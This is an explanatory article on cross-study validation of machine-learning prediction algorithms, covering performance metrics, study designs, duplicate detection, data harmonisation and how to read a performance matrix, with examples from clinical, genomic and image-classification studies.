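# Cross-study validation: testing learning algorithms on data sets they were not trained on

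## Why good scores within one study can mislead

Cross-study validation tests a learning algorithm, which is a procedure that turns data into a prediction rule. Researchers train the algorithm on data from one or more studies, then test the resulting rule on other studies of the same question. A study here is a data set that one group collected under one protocol; some fields call it a source, cohort, site or domain. The method developed in cancer genomics, where several laboratories had often published data on the same question. Researchers use it to find out how much of a rule's accuracy remains when the patients, instruments and staff are different.

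*Deep learning in the early diagnosis of acute aortic dissection* reviews models that look for this condition, a tear in the wall of the body's largest artery, in routine hospital data. One of the models scored 0.86 on its internal test, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but only 0.67 at an outside hospital. Its score there rose to 0.74 after its developers continued training it on that hospital's own patients. The 0.86 may well have been a fair estimate for the patients it came from, but it overstated how well the model would work at the second hospital.

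### Algorithms, models and scores

Trippa, Waldron and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian nonparametric cross-study validation of prediction methods*, use "algorithm" for the training method and "model" for the rule that the method produces from one data set. For example, ridge regression, a form of linear regression that keeps the coefficients small, is an algorithm, and "risk = 0.4 × gene A − 0.1 × gene B" is a model. Some scores describe one model that a clinic might install, and others describe how good an algorithm's models tend to be. Dam, de Bruin and colleagues (2025), in *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction*, applied XGBoost, an algorithm that adds up many small decision trees, to intensive care records from three Dutch hospitals and got four models, one for each hospital and a fourth from two of the hospitals combined.

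The literature often uses two scores, the AUC and the C-index. The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, also AUROC) is the chance that a model gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one. Suppose two patients who later returned to intensive care had risk scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two who stayed well had 0.6 and 0.1. The model orders three of the four possible pairs correctly, so the AUC is 0.75. The C-index is the equivalent for survival times, the share of comparable patient pairs that the model ranks correctly. If three patients die after one, three and five years, and their predicted risks were 0.8, 0.3 and 0.5, the model ranks two of the three pairs correctly, so the C-index is 0.67. Some pairs are not comparable because a patient left the study early. If one patient drops out after two years and another dies after four, nobody knows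 who lived longer, so the pair does not count.

Both scores measure only ranking, so a model can keep a high AUC on new data and still fail in use. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) gives an example. The image classifiers were trained on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health, and their cut-offs for raising an alarm were chosen on the same source. On CheXpert, an outside collection, one classifier still ranked images for oedema (fluid in the lungs) with an AUC above 0.82, but its sensitivity, the share of true cases it flagged, fell from 0.424 to 0.008. Dam and colleagues found a similar problem with predicted risks. A model from a Rotterdam hospital that does no cardiac surgery gave Amsterdam's cardiac surgery patients an average risk of 6.0% of returning to intensive care or dying within a week of discharge, but only about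 2.2% did.

### What cross-validation inside one study estimates

Researchers usually score an algorithm on a single data set by within-study cross-validation. With 100 patients and five folds, a researcher trains a model on 80 patients, tests it on the other 20, repeats this until every patient has been in the test set once, and averages the five scores. No model is tested on patients it was trained on, so memorised cases don't inflate the average.

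Cross-validation within one study estimates performance on further patients from the same source. In *Perspectives on validation of clinical predictive algorithms*, de Hond, Shah and colleagues (2023) define internal validation, which includes cross-validation, as testing on data that differ from the training data but come from the same underlying population. They call internal validation necessary but not sufficient for safe clinical use.

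Let P_s be the distribution that generates the patients of study s, including both predictors and outcomes, and let f_s be the model that the algorithm produces from study s. Cross-validation within s estimates the expected score of f_s on new patients from P_s. The estimate is slightly pessimistic because each fold trains on 80 patients instead of 100. A hospital v considering adopting the model needs the expected score of f_s on patients from P_v. The two expected scores are equal if P_s and P_v are the same distribution. If the distributions differ, the first score can be higher or lower than the second by any amount. Adding patients to study s makes the estimate for P_s more precise but gives no information about P_v.

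An invented example shows how cross-validation can mislead even when it is done correctly. Hospital A has a fixed X-ray machine and a portable one, which staff wheel to patients too ill to move. The portable machine takes the images of 80% of patients with the disease and 20% of those without it. Suppose a model has learned to recognise the machine but nothing about the disease. Given a random pair of one ill and one healthy patient, the model is right when the ill patient had the portable machine and the healthy one had the fixed machine, which happens with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The two patients tie with probability 0.32, and ties count half, so the AUC is 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80. Every fold within hospital A contains the same link between machine and illness, so every fold gives about 0.80, however carefully the researcher draws the folds. At hospital B, which has only one machine, all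 patients tie and the AUC is 0.50. Hospital C uses its portable machine mostly for routine checks on healthy people, so the two percentages are swapped and the AUC is 0.20.

Scores like hospital C's do occur. In *Cross-Dataset Generalization in Phonocardiogram Murmur Classification*, a benchmark on heart-sound recordings, two older machine-learning methods had internal AUCs of 0.670 and 0.690 but scored only 0.305 and 0.324 on one outside collection, well below the 0.5 expected from random guessing. Trippa and colleagues leave within-study scores out of their analysis because systematic errors or batch effects (distortions from when, where or how a laboratory processed its samples) might inflate them.

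This problem is different from cross-validation done incorrectly, although both can produce misleadingly high scores. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) illustrates both with controlled scenarios. In one, the labels were random, so there was nothing to predict, but accuracy was 93.3% because the test cases had mistakenly been used to choose the predictors. When only the training data were used to choose them, accuracy fell to 51.7%. In another scenario, accuracy was 93.0% when patients from every medical centre appeared in both training and test data, and 76.7% when whole centres were left out of training. The higher figure is a good estimate for new patients at those same centres, but not for patients at a new centre. The guide's rule is to split the data at the level of whatever will be new when the model is used.

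The size of the loss also depends on which scores are compared. The model that Dam and colleagues trained at the Amsterdam university hospital had an AUC of 76.5 (out of 100) there, 71.0 at OLVG, another Amsterdam hospital, and 69.2 at Maasstad in Rotterdam. Most of the 7.3-point drop at Maasstad seems to come from patients who are harder to rank, because a model trained on Maasstad's own patients reached only 70.9 there, 1.7 points more than the imported model. The gap between imported and local models was larger at the university hospital, where the OLVG and Maasstad models trailed the local model by 6.0 and 6.8 points.

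The score does not always fall on data from another study. In the chest X-ray study, the average AUC of the same oedema classifier, over the ten findings that could be compared, rose from 0.829 within its own collection to 0.893 on VinDr-CXR, perhaps because the labels there were cleaner. Alpers and Westphal (2026), in *An estimand framework to guide model and algorithm validation in predictive modelling*, used data from a large international stroke trial to predict death within 14 days. They found that moving to a country absent from the training data lowered AUC by about 0.012 on average, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 0.051 to a gain of 0.028. All the patients had entered one trial under the same criteria, which presumably made the countries more alike than unrelated hospitals would be, yet the results still varied considerably from country to country. An analyst with only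 one study cannot tell whether the score would rise, fall or stay about the same on another.

### Two designs: leave-one-in and leave-one-study-out

There are two standard ways to test across several studies. In the leave-one-in design, the researcher trains a model on one study, tests it on each of the others, and repeats this with every study as the training set. In the leave-one-study-out design, the researcher trains on all studies but one, tests on the one left out, and repeats this until each study has been left out once. With four studies, both designs produce four models. The leave-one-in design gives twelve scores, since each model is tested on three studies, and the leave-one-study-out design gives four. With S studies, the first design gives S(S − 1) scores and the second gives S.

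A research group can use leave-one-in scores to estimate how well a model trained on its own data is likely to work elsewhere. The scores also help to expose a study that agrees with none of the others, because its scores differ from the rest, whereas pooled training can hide it. Trippa and colleagues favour the design in genomics for this reason, and because differences in sampling and technology make the studies hard to combine. In *Combining mass spectrometry and machine learning models*, Rocchi, Nicitra and colleagues (2026) trained a model at each of three Italian hospitals to predict from mass spectra whether a bacterium resists the antibiotic meropenem, and tested each model at all three. Within-hospital AUCs were 0.792 in Catania, 0.838 in Milan and 0.860 in Rome, and scores between hospitals were generally lower. The Rome model performed best at the other hospitals, which the researchers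 attributed to its larger and more varied training set.

Leave-one-study-out scores suit a developer who plans to pool all available data and wants to know how the resulting model will perform at the next site. *Diagnosing the Information Limits of In Vitro Drug Release* applies this design to 113 published studies of drug-carrying particles, holding out each in turn. For the release exponent, which describes the shape of the release curve, R² (the share of variation that the predictions explain) was 0.156 in ordinary cross-validation with grouped data and −0.061 with whole studies held out. A negative R² means that predicting the average every time would have done better.

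Published work uses these names inconsistently, and "leave-one-study-out" can refer to either design. *Machine learning approaches to predict lupus disease activity from gene expression data* uses a "study-based cross-validation" that trains on one data set and tests on the other two, though the name suggests holding out one study. De Hond and colleagues describe a "leave-one-site-out" or "internal-external" validation, which trains on all sites but one. The abbreviation LOSO is also ambiguous, since it can stand for leaving out a study, a site or a single subject. Below, "leave-one-in" always means training on one study, and "leave-one-study-out" always means training on all but one. In other papers, the number of studies in each training set shows which design they used.

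### Specialist and generalist algorithms

Within-study and cross-study validation can rank algorithms differently, as Bernau, Riester and colleagues (2014) found in breast-cancer data. Their paper, *Cross-study validation for the assessment of prediction algorithms*, distinguishes "specialist" algorithms, which perform well when training and use share one population and one experimental setting, from "generalist" algorithms, whose models may be less than optimal on their own population but do reasonably well across many. Suppose one algorithm averages an AUC of 0.80 within studies and 0.60 between them, and another averages 0.74 and 0.68. The first has the better within-study score, but the second is the better choice if the model will be used elsewhere.

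A specialist model is preferable when a hospital trains on its own records, uses the model on its own patients and can retrain it. The university hospital in the Dutch study is in roughly that position. Its own model scored 76.5 on its patients, against 71.1 for a model trained on pooled data from the other two hospitals. A generalist is preferable when the training samples come from one tightly controlled setting and the model is meant for many others, or when the receiving hospitals have too few patients to train their own. Bernau and colleagues argue that genomics mostly needs generalists, because its studies tend to use samples that were convenient to collect, which seldom represent the patients a test is meant for.

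Penalizing an algorithm for failing to generalize to every study can be unfair. Trippa and colleagues imagine a disease whose outcome depends on different predictors in different regions. No algorithm could learn one region's pattern from another region's data, so they would compare algorithms within each group of similar studies instead. De Hond and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion from the clinical side. They argue that where performance varies a lot between places, one global model may be untenable and each place may need its own updated version.

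### Where the method came from

*An empirical assessment of validation practices for molecular classifiers* (Castaldi, Dahabreh and Ioannidis, 2011) examined 35 studies that had tested a molecular classifier (a rule that sorts patients by gene or protein measurements) on independent data. In the 28 studies that allowed a comparison, median sensitivity was 94% in internal cross-validation and 88% in independent validation. Median specificity, the share of unaffected people whom the test correctly clears, fell from 98% to 81%. It is unclear how much of this came from real differences between data sources, since most of the studies had also cross-validated in ways likely to overstate accuracy. Most of the independent tests were also too small to be conclusive individually, and the median study had a 36% chance of detecting a 20% drop in sensitivity. Among the 758 papers that cited the 35 studies,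 the survey found only one further independent validation of any of these classifiers.

An overlapping group of statisticians around Giovanni Parmigiani, Levi Waldron and Lorenzo Trippa then developed the formal method between 2013 and 2015. Bernau and colleagues set out the procedure and compared it with ordinary cross-validation, and Trippa and colleagues added a statistical model for the resulting table of scores. In his 2018 talk *Validation and Replicability of Prediction Algorithms in Oncology*, Parmigiani distinguished this work from a similar exercise in which the group had tested 14 published ovarian-cancer models on 10 data sets. That exercise evaluated particular existing models, whereas cross-study validation trains a new model on each study to evaluate the learning algorithm.

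Independent testing of any kind is still uncommon in clinical prediction. Alpers and Westphal searched titles and abstracts by keyword and found an external validation in 604 (13.9%) of 4,354 publications on clinical prediction models from 2025. That was the highest share in any year since 2001, though their search may have missed some validations.

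## Preparing the studies and building the performance matrix

The leave-one-in design produces a square table of scores, the performance matrix, with one row for each training study and one column for each test study. Calculating the scores takes a few lines of code, and most of the work comes earlier, in deciding which studies to include, looking for patients who appear in more than one, and putting the predictors and outcomes into a common form. A mistake at that stage can change the scores in a whole row or column, and it can rarely be detected from the scores alone.

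### Choosing the studies

Trippa and colleagues formally require only that independent studies measure the predictors in similar ways, but they were much stricter in their own application, which was to predict the survival of patients with ovarian cancer from gene activity in the tumour. They accepted only studies that reported overall survival for at least 40 late-stage serous tumours. Nine studies qualified, with between 42 and 420 patients each. Because tumour type and stage are the same throughout, a low score between two of these studies is unlikely to mean that they dealt with different diseases.

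The outcome needs the same care. In their breast-cancer work, Bernau and colleagues used the time until metastasis because the available data sets recorded it more often than any other survival outcome. Sometimes a researcher can calculate a common outcome from the raw measurements. Partin, Vasanthakumari and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking community drug response prediction models*, did this for five public drug screens, in which laboratories had exposed cancer cell lines (cells that keep multiplying in a dish) to drugs at several doses. They fitted the same type of curve to every pair of drug and cell line, dropped the pairs that the curve fitted badly, and calculated the area under each curve over one fixed range of doses. This area is also called AUC, but it measures how well cells survive a drug and is unrelated to the AUC used for ranking patients. The recalculation could not remove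 every difference between the screens. GDSCv1 had counted living cells with a different chemical test from most of the others, which probably lowers the scores when a model is trained on GDSCv1 and tested on one of those screens, or the reverse.

Each study also needs enough cases of the outcome. If a test study has only 10 positive cases, one misclassified case lowers sensitivity by 10 percentage points. Leinonen, Wong and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification*, combined databases of electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity) from China, the United States and Europe. They kept a diagnosis only if at least four of their five sources had 50 or more recordings of it, which left 16 diagnoses and the label for sinus rhythm, the heart's normal rhythm. They also left out a database from St Petersburg.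 It held 74 recordings of 30 minutes each, and only 21 of them carried any of the chosen labels. The other databases held thousands of recordings that lasted from a few seconds to about two and a half minutes.

Researchers should set the rules for including studies before they see any scores. Dropping a study because its scores are low raises the average even though the algorithm is no better. But strict rules also make the studies more alike, which makes the matrix less useful for predicting how the algorithm will perform at a hospital that resembles none of them.

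### Patients who appear in more than one study

If some patients belong to both study i and study j, a model trained on i has already seen part of its test set. Suppose study j has 200 patients, 40 of whom also belong to study i. A model that has memorised those 40 classifies all of them correctly. If it also classifies 96 of the other 160 correctly, or 60%, its accuracy on study j is 136 out of 200, or 68%, although its accuracy on new patients is only 60%.

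Real data can be much worse than this. In *A Dataset-Centric Benchmark of Deep Learning Methods for Grape Leaf Disease Classification*, Canoski, Spasev and colleagues (2026) trained one type of image classifier on each of six public collections of grape-leaf photographs and tested it on all six. The classifier chose among four labels: healthy, black rot, leaf blight, and esca (also called black measles). Here are the accuracies for four of the collections, with training sets in rows and test sets in columns.

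| Trained on | GVLiD | PlantVillage | GLDD | New Plant Diseases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GVLiD | 0.897 | 0.290 | 0.325 | 0.273 |
| PlantVillage | 0.167 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| GLDD | 0.222 | 0.990 | 1.000 | 0.992 |
| New Plant Diseases | 0.232 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

New Plant Diseases contains every grape image in PlantVillage, and both contain all the images in GLDD, so the three collections are largely the same photographs. A researcher who had only these three would conclude that the classifier transfers almost perfectly. GVLiD consists of vineyard photographs and shares no identical images with the others. Models trained on GVLiD and tested on one of the other three, or the reverse, score between 0.167 and 0.325, about what random guessing among four labels would give.

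Identical images do not explain all of the high scores. Another collection, PDR2018, shares only 89 images with PlantVillage, yet a model trained on PDR2018 scored 0.990 on PlantVillage. The comparison may have missed copies that had been resized or re-saved. Or the photographers may have worked in such similar conditions that testing on the other collection is hardly harder than testing within one.

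Public data sets can contain copies of the same samples. Researchers reuse samples from other groups, especially healthy controls, and deposit them again as part of a new data set, according to *BioDataome*, which describes a database of gene-activity studies. Organisers of annual competitions release old images with new annotations. *A Global Atlas of Digital Dermatology to Map Innovation and Disparities* (2026) compares 29 nominally separate public collections of skin images and finds strong similarities between competition data and the hospital archives they came from. Testing a model on a data set so closely related to its training data can look like external validation but mostly repeats internal validation.

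Kirchhoff, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset Collections*, searched for copies among about 565,000 public 3D medical scans. Many of these came from collections assembled from earlier collections, and some data sets circulate under two names. The team found at least 118,487 pairs of duplicates. Of the 253 data sets, 136 overlapped with at least one other, and 107 of those formed a single connected network. Removing the surplus copies reduced the number of scans by only 7.2%, but the number of overlapping data sets matters more for cross-study validation, because a modest number of shared patients can spoil the comparison between two studies.

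### Finding copies and merging related data

Patient identifiers are the easiest way to find copies, but public data often lack them. Leinonen and colleagues had identifiers for one of their sources, the Shandong Provincial Hospital in China. They found 144 recordings there with the same patient, date, diagnoses and length as another recording, and 132 of these also had identical signals. The other four sources had no identifiers, so the researchers could not check them for repeated patients.

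Without identifiers, the researcher has to compare the measurements themselves. A checksum, a short code that a computer calculates from a file, finds only exact copies, since even a change in compression produces a different code. Canoski and colleagues compared decoded pixels instead, which finds identical images whatever their file names. Kirchhoff and colleagues used a looser method, perceptual hashing, which shrinks each scan to a grid of 16 × 16 × 16 points and records whether each of the 4,096 points is brighter or darker than the median. Two scans count as copies if their codes differ at no more than 100 points. For example, suppose a scan has four points of brightness 10, 20, 30 and 40. The median is 25 and the code is 0011. Doubling every value leaves the code unchanged, so the method still finds the copy, but flipping the scan changes the code to 1100, and the method misses the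 copy.

The team then checked 5,000 pairs by hand. Of the 1,000 that the method had flagged, 989 were real duplicates. The other 4,000 were unflagged pairs of a scan and its nearest neighbour, but 974 of them were also duplicates, many of them different reconstructions of the same scan. Hashing alone found fewer than half of the 118,487 duplicate pairs. The team found the rest by making adjustments for particular data sets and tracing the history of the data by hand, so researchers should read the original papers as well as run the software.

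For gene activity data, the doppelgangR package from Bioconductor, a public library of genomics software, compares the profiles of every pair of samples and flags pairs that are suspiciously alike. It also compares clinical details and looks for repeated identifiers. Comparing profiles works best for cancers with unstable genomes, where tumours from two patients usually differ more than two measurements of the same tumour do.

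When two studies share some patients, the researcher can delete the copies from one of them. Bernau and colleagues did this for a large breast-cancer data set after finding that it contained samples from another of their eight data sets. Another option is to delete the shared patients from the test study only when scoring that pair, which keeps both studies complete for the rest of the matrix.

It can be better to merge data sets that share an origin into a single study, even if no patient appears twice. Leinonen and colleagues merged the ECG databases PTB and PTB-XL, which have a common German origin, as well as two databases from the same Chinese competition and two from hospitals in Shaoxing and Ningbo. This reduced eight databases to five sources, which would reduce the number of cross-study scores in a leave-one-in matrix from 56 to 20. Some of the lost scores, such as PTB to PTB-XL,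 would have been closer to a within-study test. But the Shaoxing and Ningbo data come from different hospitals, so a score between them might have been informative.

### Aligning predictors

A model trained on study i needs the same inputs in study j. The nine ovarian-cancer studies used five kinds of microarray, chips that measure the activity of thousands of genes at once, and each kind covers a different set of genes. Trippa and colleagues translated the chips' codes into standard gene names and kept only the genes that all five kinds measure. To check how much this reduced accuracy, they ran ridge regression within each study, once with all available genes and once with only the common ones. The C-index fell by less than 0.01 on average. The loss was probably small because the activity of many genes rises and falls together, so the remaining genes carry much of the missing genes' information.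 It could be larger for a small panel of genes, or for a disease in which one particular gene matters a great deal.

Signals and images need a common format. Leinonen and colleagues converted every ECG to 250 measurements a second and a length of 4,096 measurements, or about 16 seconds. They cut longer recordings at random and padded shorter ones with zeros. A ten-second recording contributes 2,500 measurements, so the other 1,596 are zeros. Because some sources have recordings of one standard length and others don't, a neural network could in principle learn to recognise a source from the amount of padding, much as the hypothetical X-ray model in the previous section recognised the machine.

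Partin and colleagues avoided the problem by taking the predictors for every cell line from a single public database, so a given cell line has the same gene activity values whichever laboratory tested the drugs. The scores between screens therefore reflect differences in the drug tests and in the choice of drugs and cell lines, but not differences in how laboratories measure gene activity. Accuracy would probably drop further in a hospital that has to measure its own patients' gene activity.

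The screens also share some of their cell lines. The database has gene activity for 1,007 lines, while CTRPv2 covers 720 and GDSCv1 covers 546. If every line in the benchmark has a gene-activity profile, the two screens must have at least 720 + 546 − 1,007 = 259 lines in common. These are not duplicates in the usual sense, since each laboratory did its own drug tests. But a score from training on CTRPv2 and testing on GDSCv1 is weak evidence of how well a model predicts for cell lines that nobody has tested before. Whether to keep the shared lines depends on whether the model will be used on known lines or new ones.

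### Aligning outcomes

Different studies may use different names for one disease, or one name for different things. Canoski and colleagues could treat esca and black measles as the same disease, and likewise leaf blight and Isariopsis leaf spot. They left three collections out of the matrix because the diseases in those collections did not fit the common four. In a separate experiment on locating mildew in photographs, two data sets had the same two disease names but different conventions for drawing boxes around diseased areas, so a model trained on one scored badly on the other even where it recognised the disease.

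In the ECG study, four sources used SNOMED CT, an international system of clinical terms, and the Shandong hospital used statements from the American Heart Association. Leinonen and colleagues worked with two cardiologists to translate between the two vocabularies. The Shandong data separate atrial fibrillation (an irregular heart rhythm) with a fast heartbeat from atrial fibrillation with a slow one, and the researchers merged these because the other sources had only one code. They also merged a long delay between two phases of the heartbeat with the diagnosis that usually follows from it. They removed 2,496 of Shandong's 25,770 recordings because these had no usable label after the translation.

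Sinus rhythm was harder to translate because the American statements have no separate entry for it. A normal ECG is in sinus rhythm by definition, but an abnormal one may or may not be. The researchers therefore trained a logistic regression on the other four sources to predict sinus rhythm from the 16 other diagnoses, and used it to label Shandong's abnormal recordings. By their figures, those were about 9,400 of the 23,274 remaining recordings. This is reasonable if Shandong is used only for training. It is more doubtful when Shandong is the test study, because some of the correct answers for sinus rhythm then come from a model that learned from the same sources as the model under test, so the score for that label may be too high. It would be safer to leave sinus rhythm out whenever Shandong is the test study, or to score it only on recordings where a doctor's statement determines the label.

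### Calculating the scores

Let Z(k, i, j) be the score that a model from algorithm k gets when it trains on study i and predicts the outcomes in study j. Each algorithm has its own matrix, and every algorithm has to use the same prepared studies. The procedure is:

```
for each algorithm k:
    for each study i:
        choose the settings of k, using only study i
        train a model on all of study i with those settings
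        for each study j other than i:
            Z(k, i, j) = score of the model on study j
        optional:
            Z(k, i, i) = cross-validated score of k within study i,
                         choosing the settings afresh in each fold
```

The settings include how strongly ridge regression shrinks its coefficients. If the researcher picks the value that works best on study j, then study j has been used to build the model and is no longer an independent test. The same applies to preparing the data. If a model needs each gene to have an average of zero, the researcher calculates the gene's average in study i and subtracts that same number in study j. Partin and colleagues point out that a test screen's inputs can differ slightly from run to run, because each run takes its scaling from a different part of the training screen. Subtracting study j's own average instead is a kind of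 batch correction, which raises problems discussed in a later section.

With eight studies, each algorithm needs 8 final models and produces 56 cross-study scores. Choosing the settings takes far more computing. If the researcher tries ten values of one setting and judges each by five-fold cross-validation, every study needs 50 trial models before the final one, for a total of 8 × 51 = 408 models. Filling the diagonal of the matrix with four-fold cross-validation adds 8 × 4 × 51 = 1,632 models, because the researcher repeats the whole search four times in each study.

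### What to put on the diagonal

Trippa and colleagues leave the diagonal empty because of possible batch effects. Bernau and colleagues fill it by four-fold cross-validation to compare within-study and cross-study validation. Researchers can leave the diagonal empty if they only want to know which algorithm performs best on other studies. They need to fill it to calculate a cross-study gap, the difference between the within-study and cross-study scores, but should then exclude it from any average meant to describe performance in other studies.

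The diagonal and the rest of a row may differ for reasons other than the change of study. In the procedure above, the cross-study model trains on all of study i, while each cross-validation model trains on only part of it. This makes the diagonal scores slightly pessimistic, so the gap looks smaller than it is. Partin and colleagues avoided this by splitting each screen ten times into 80% for training, 10% for deciding when to stop training and 10% for testing. The ten test scores give the diagonal entry, and models trained on the same ten portions give the scores on the other screens, so the amount of training data is the same across the row. Averaging over ten models also reduces some of the random variation between splits. Canoski and colleagues trained each model once, so small differences between their scores may be due to chance.

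The way a researcher draws the folds also affects what the diagonal of the matrix measures. Partin and colleagues drew them at random from all pairs of drug and cell line. CTRPv2 has 286,665 pairs for 720 cell lines, or about 400 for each line, so almost every cell line in a test fold must also have appeared in training with other drugs. The same holds for most drugs. Their diagonal therefore measures performance on new combinations of familiar lines and drugs, which is an easier task than predicting for a new line. This may explain some of the gap between the diagonal and the results on other screens. Medical data have a similar problem when patients appear more than once. In the Shandong data, 794 patients have several ECGs, and all of a patient's recordings should go into the same fold.

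### Choosing the score

Studies often differ in the share of patients who have the disease, and some scores change with that share even if the model works equally well. *MicroHDF* describes a method for predicting disease from gut microbes and tests it on four groups of people with and without inflammatory bowel disease. The larger class outnumbers the smaller by 1.15 to 1 in one group and by 3.4 to 1 in another.

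The effect can be seen in a hypothetical model that gives some patients a risk of 80% and everyone else a risk of 40%. In every study, it puts 40% of the ill people and 10% of the healthy people in the high-risk group. Study A has 100 ill and 100 healthy people, so the high-risk group contains 40 ill and 10 healthy people, and 80% of them are ill. Of the other 150 people, 60 are ill, or 40%, so the predicted risks are exactly right. Study B has 20 ill and 180 healthy people, so the high-risk group contains 8 ill and 18 healthy people. Only 31% of them are ill, although the model predicted 80%. The table also includes a trivial rule that calls everyone healthy and gives everyone the same risk, equal to the true share of ill people in that study.

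| Score | Model, study A | Trivial rule, study A | Model, study B | Trivial rule, study B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Accuracy, calling people ill above 50% risk | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Mean squared error of the risk (lower is better) | 0.220 | 0.250 | 0.210 | 0.090 |
| Average predicted risk | 50% | 50% | 45% | 10% |

Accuracy rises from 0.65 to 0.85, although the model recognises ill and healthy people no better than before, because it is better at recognising healthy people and study B has more of them. A model that was better at recognising ill people would have lost accuracy. Even at 0.85, the model is less accurate in study B than a rule that calls everyone healthy. Its squared error improves slightly, but that of the trivial rule improves much more. Calibration, the agreement between predicted and actual risk, is very poor, since the model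 predicts an average risk of 45% where only 10% are ill. Only the AUC stays the same, because it measures how well the model ranks ill people above healthy people, regardless of how many there are of each.

The AUC is therefore a sensible default for comparing algorithms across studies. *MicroHDF* also reports the area under the precision–recall curve, where precision is the share of the model's alarms that are correct. Precision falls from 80% to 31% in the example, so values of that area are hard to compare between test studies with different shares of cases. The AUC can also change if the ill patients in one study are at a more advanced stage and easier to recognise, which often goes together with a different share of cases. The AUC ignores calibration, so if people will use the model's predicted risks to make decisions, the researcher should build a second matrix for calibration. Any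 cut-off for raising an alarm should come from study i, like every other setting.

For continuous outcomes, the usual choices are squared error and R². Squared error depends on the outcome's units, and R² depends on how much the outcome varies in the test study. For example, if the mean squared error is 0.01 in two studies whose outcome variances are 0.04 and 0.0125, R² is 0.75 in the first and 0.20 in the second. Partin and colleagues used R², so a low score for a screen may be partly due to low variation in its outcomes. Reporting the squared error as well would help readers judge whether it is.

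Survival studies differ in how long they follow their patients. In Bernau and colleagues' breast-cancer data, median follow-up ranged from 82 to 171 months. An ordinary C-index from the longest study includes many late deaths, which may be harder or easier to predict than early ones. Trippa and colleagues used a version that counts a pair of patients only if the earlier death occurs within three years. It also corrects for patients who leave a study early, provided that their leaving is unrelated to their prognosis. This version measures prediction over the same period in every study, but ignores any information from later deaths.

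### Training studies of different sizes

A model trained on 420 patients estimates the effect of each gene more precisely than a model trained on 110, so a large study's row tends to have higher scores even if its data are no better than the others'. In the drug screens, CTRPv2 has 286,665 measurements and the smallest screen, gCSI, has 4,941. Models trained on CTRPv2 generally did best on the other screens. Partin and colleagues attribute this to its size and to the variety of its drugs and cell lines, but their matrix can't show how much each contributed.

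Trippa and colleagues gave every training study the same number of patients, using the six of the nine ovarian studies that had at least 110. They drew 110 patients at random from each study, trained a model on them, and tested it on all the patients in each of the other five. They repeated this 200 times and entered the average score for each combination of training and test study in the matrix. For one algorithm, this meant training 1,200 models and averaging 6,000 scores into 30 entries. Averaging matters most for the largest study, because each draw includes only about a quarter of its patients and could be unusually good or bad. The smallest of the six has exactly 110 patients, so every draw is the whole study.

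To include the other three studies, the researchers repeated the exercise with 42 training patients, the size of the smallest study. Using fewer training patients keeps more studies in the matrix but produces weak models, which may hide differences between algorithms. Using more gives models closer to those people would use, but the small studies can then serve only as test sets, and their scores will be less certain.

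Training on equal-sized sets shows whether a patient's data from one study is as useful for training as a patient's data from another, which can reveal a possible problem with a study's data. A hospital that wants to install one of the models will train it on all the patients available, so scores from full-size training sets are more relevant for that purpose. If the studies differ a lot in size, it is worth calculating both sets of scores.

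Even then, the same number of records may not provide the same amount of information. A sample of 4,941 measurements from CTRPv2 would use less than 2% of that data set and include about ten measurements for each of 494 drugs, while gCSI has about 309 for each of its 16 drugs. In survival data, a model's precision depends mostly on the number of deaths. If one study followed its patients for ten years and another for two, 110 patients from the first will usually include more deaths and give a better model.

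## Reading the performance matrix

Suppose four hospitals, A to D, have each published a study of the same disease, and a researcher has filled in the matrix for one algorithm, using AUC as the score. All the numbers are invented. Rows show the training study and columns the test study, so the 0.72 in row B, column A is the AUC of a model trained on B and tested on A. The row and column means leave out the diagonal.

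| Algorithm 1, trained on | A | B | C | D | Row mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.633 |
| B | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.657 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.51 | 0.630 |
| D | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.523 |
| Column mean | 0.653 | 0.637 | 0.627 | 0.527 | 0.611 |

Not every paper uses this layout. *Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity* (2026), a comparison of programs that locate objects in photographs, has a table with the test sets in the rows. A reader who assumes the rows are training sets will mistake a poor training set for a difficult test set.

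The diagonal entries average 0.813 and the other twelve average 0.611, so the cross-study gap is 0.20. The algorithm scores 0.313 better than guessing within studies but only 0.111 better between studies, about 35% as much.

The row mean indicates how good a study is for training, and the column mean indicates how well models trained on the other studies predict its patients. D has the lowest row and column means but the highest score on the diagonal, 0.85. A researcher who had only the cross-validation results would think D was the most promising of the four data sets. Without D, the diagonal averages 0.80 and the six remaining cross-study scores average 0.697, so the gap is 0.10, half the gap with D included.

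### Comparing two algorithms

The researcher now fills in the matrix for a second algorithm on the same four studies.

| Algorithm 2, trained on | A | B | C | D | Row mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.660 |
| B | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.670 |
| C | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.653 |
| D | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.537 |
| Column mean | 0.673 | 0.660 | 0.653 | 0.533 | 0.630 |

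Algorithm 2 has a lower diagonal mean than algorithm 1 (0.775 versus 0.813) but a higher off-diagonal mean (0.630 versus 0.611). Algorithm 1 therefore ranks first under cross-validation and algorithm 2 ranks first under cross-study validation, so algorithm 1 behaves like a specialist and algorithm 2 like a generalist.

The off-diagonal means differ by only 0.019, but Algorithm 2 scores higher in eleven of the twelve cross-study entries and ties in the other (B to D). Its average lead is 0.028 in the six entries that do not involve D and 0.01 in the six that do. Where both algorithms are close to guessing, their scores can't differ much, so an outlier study such as D makes any two algorithms look more alike than they are.

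### Weak rows and weak columns

A weak row means that models trained on that study do badly on the others. One possible reason is that the study is small. Among the drug screens that Partin and colleagues compared, models trained on the two smallest, gCSI and CCLE, had mostly negative or near-zero R² on the other screens.

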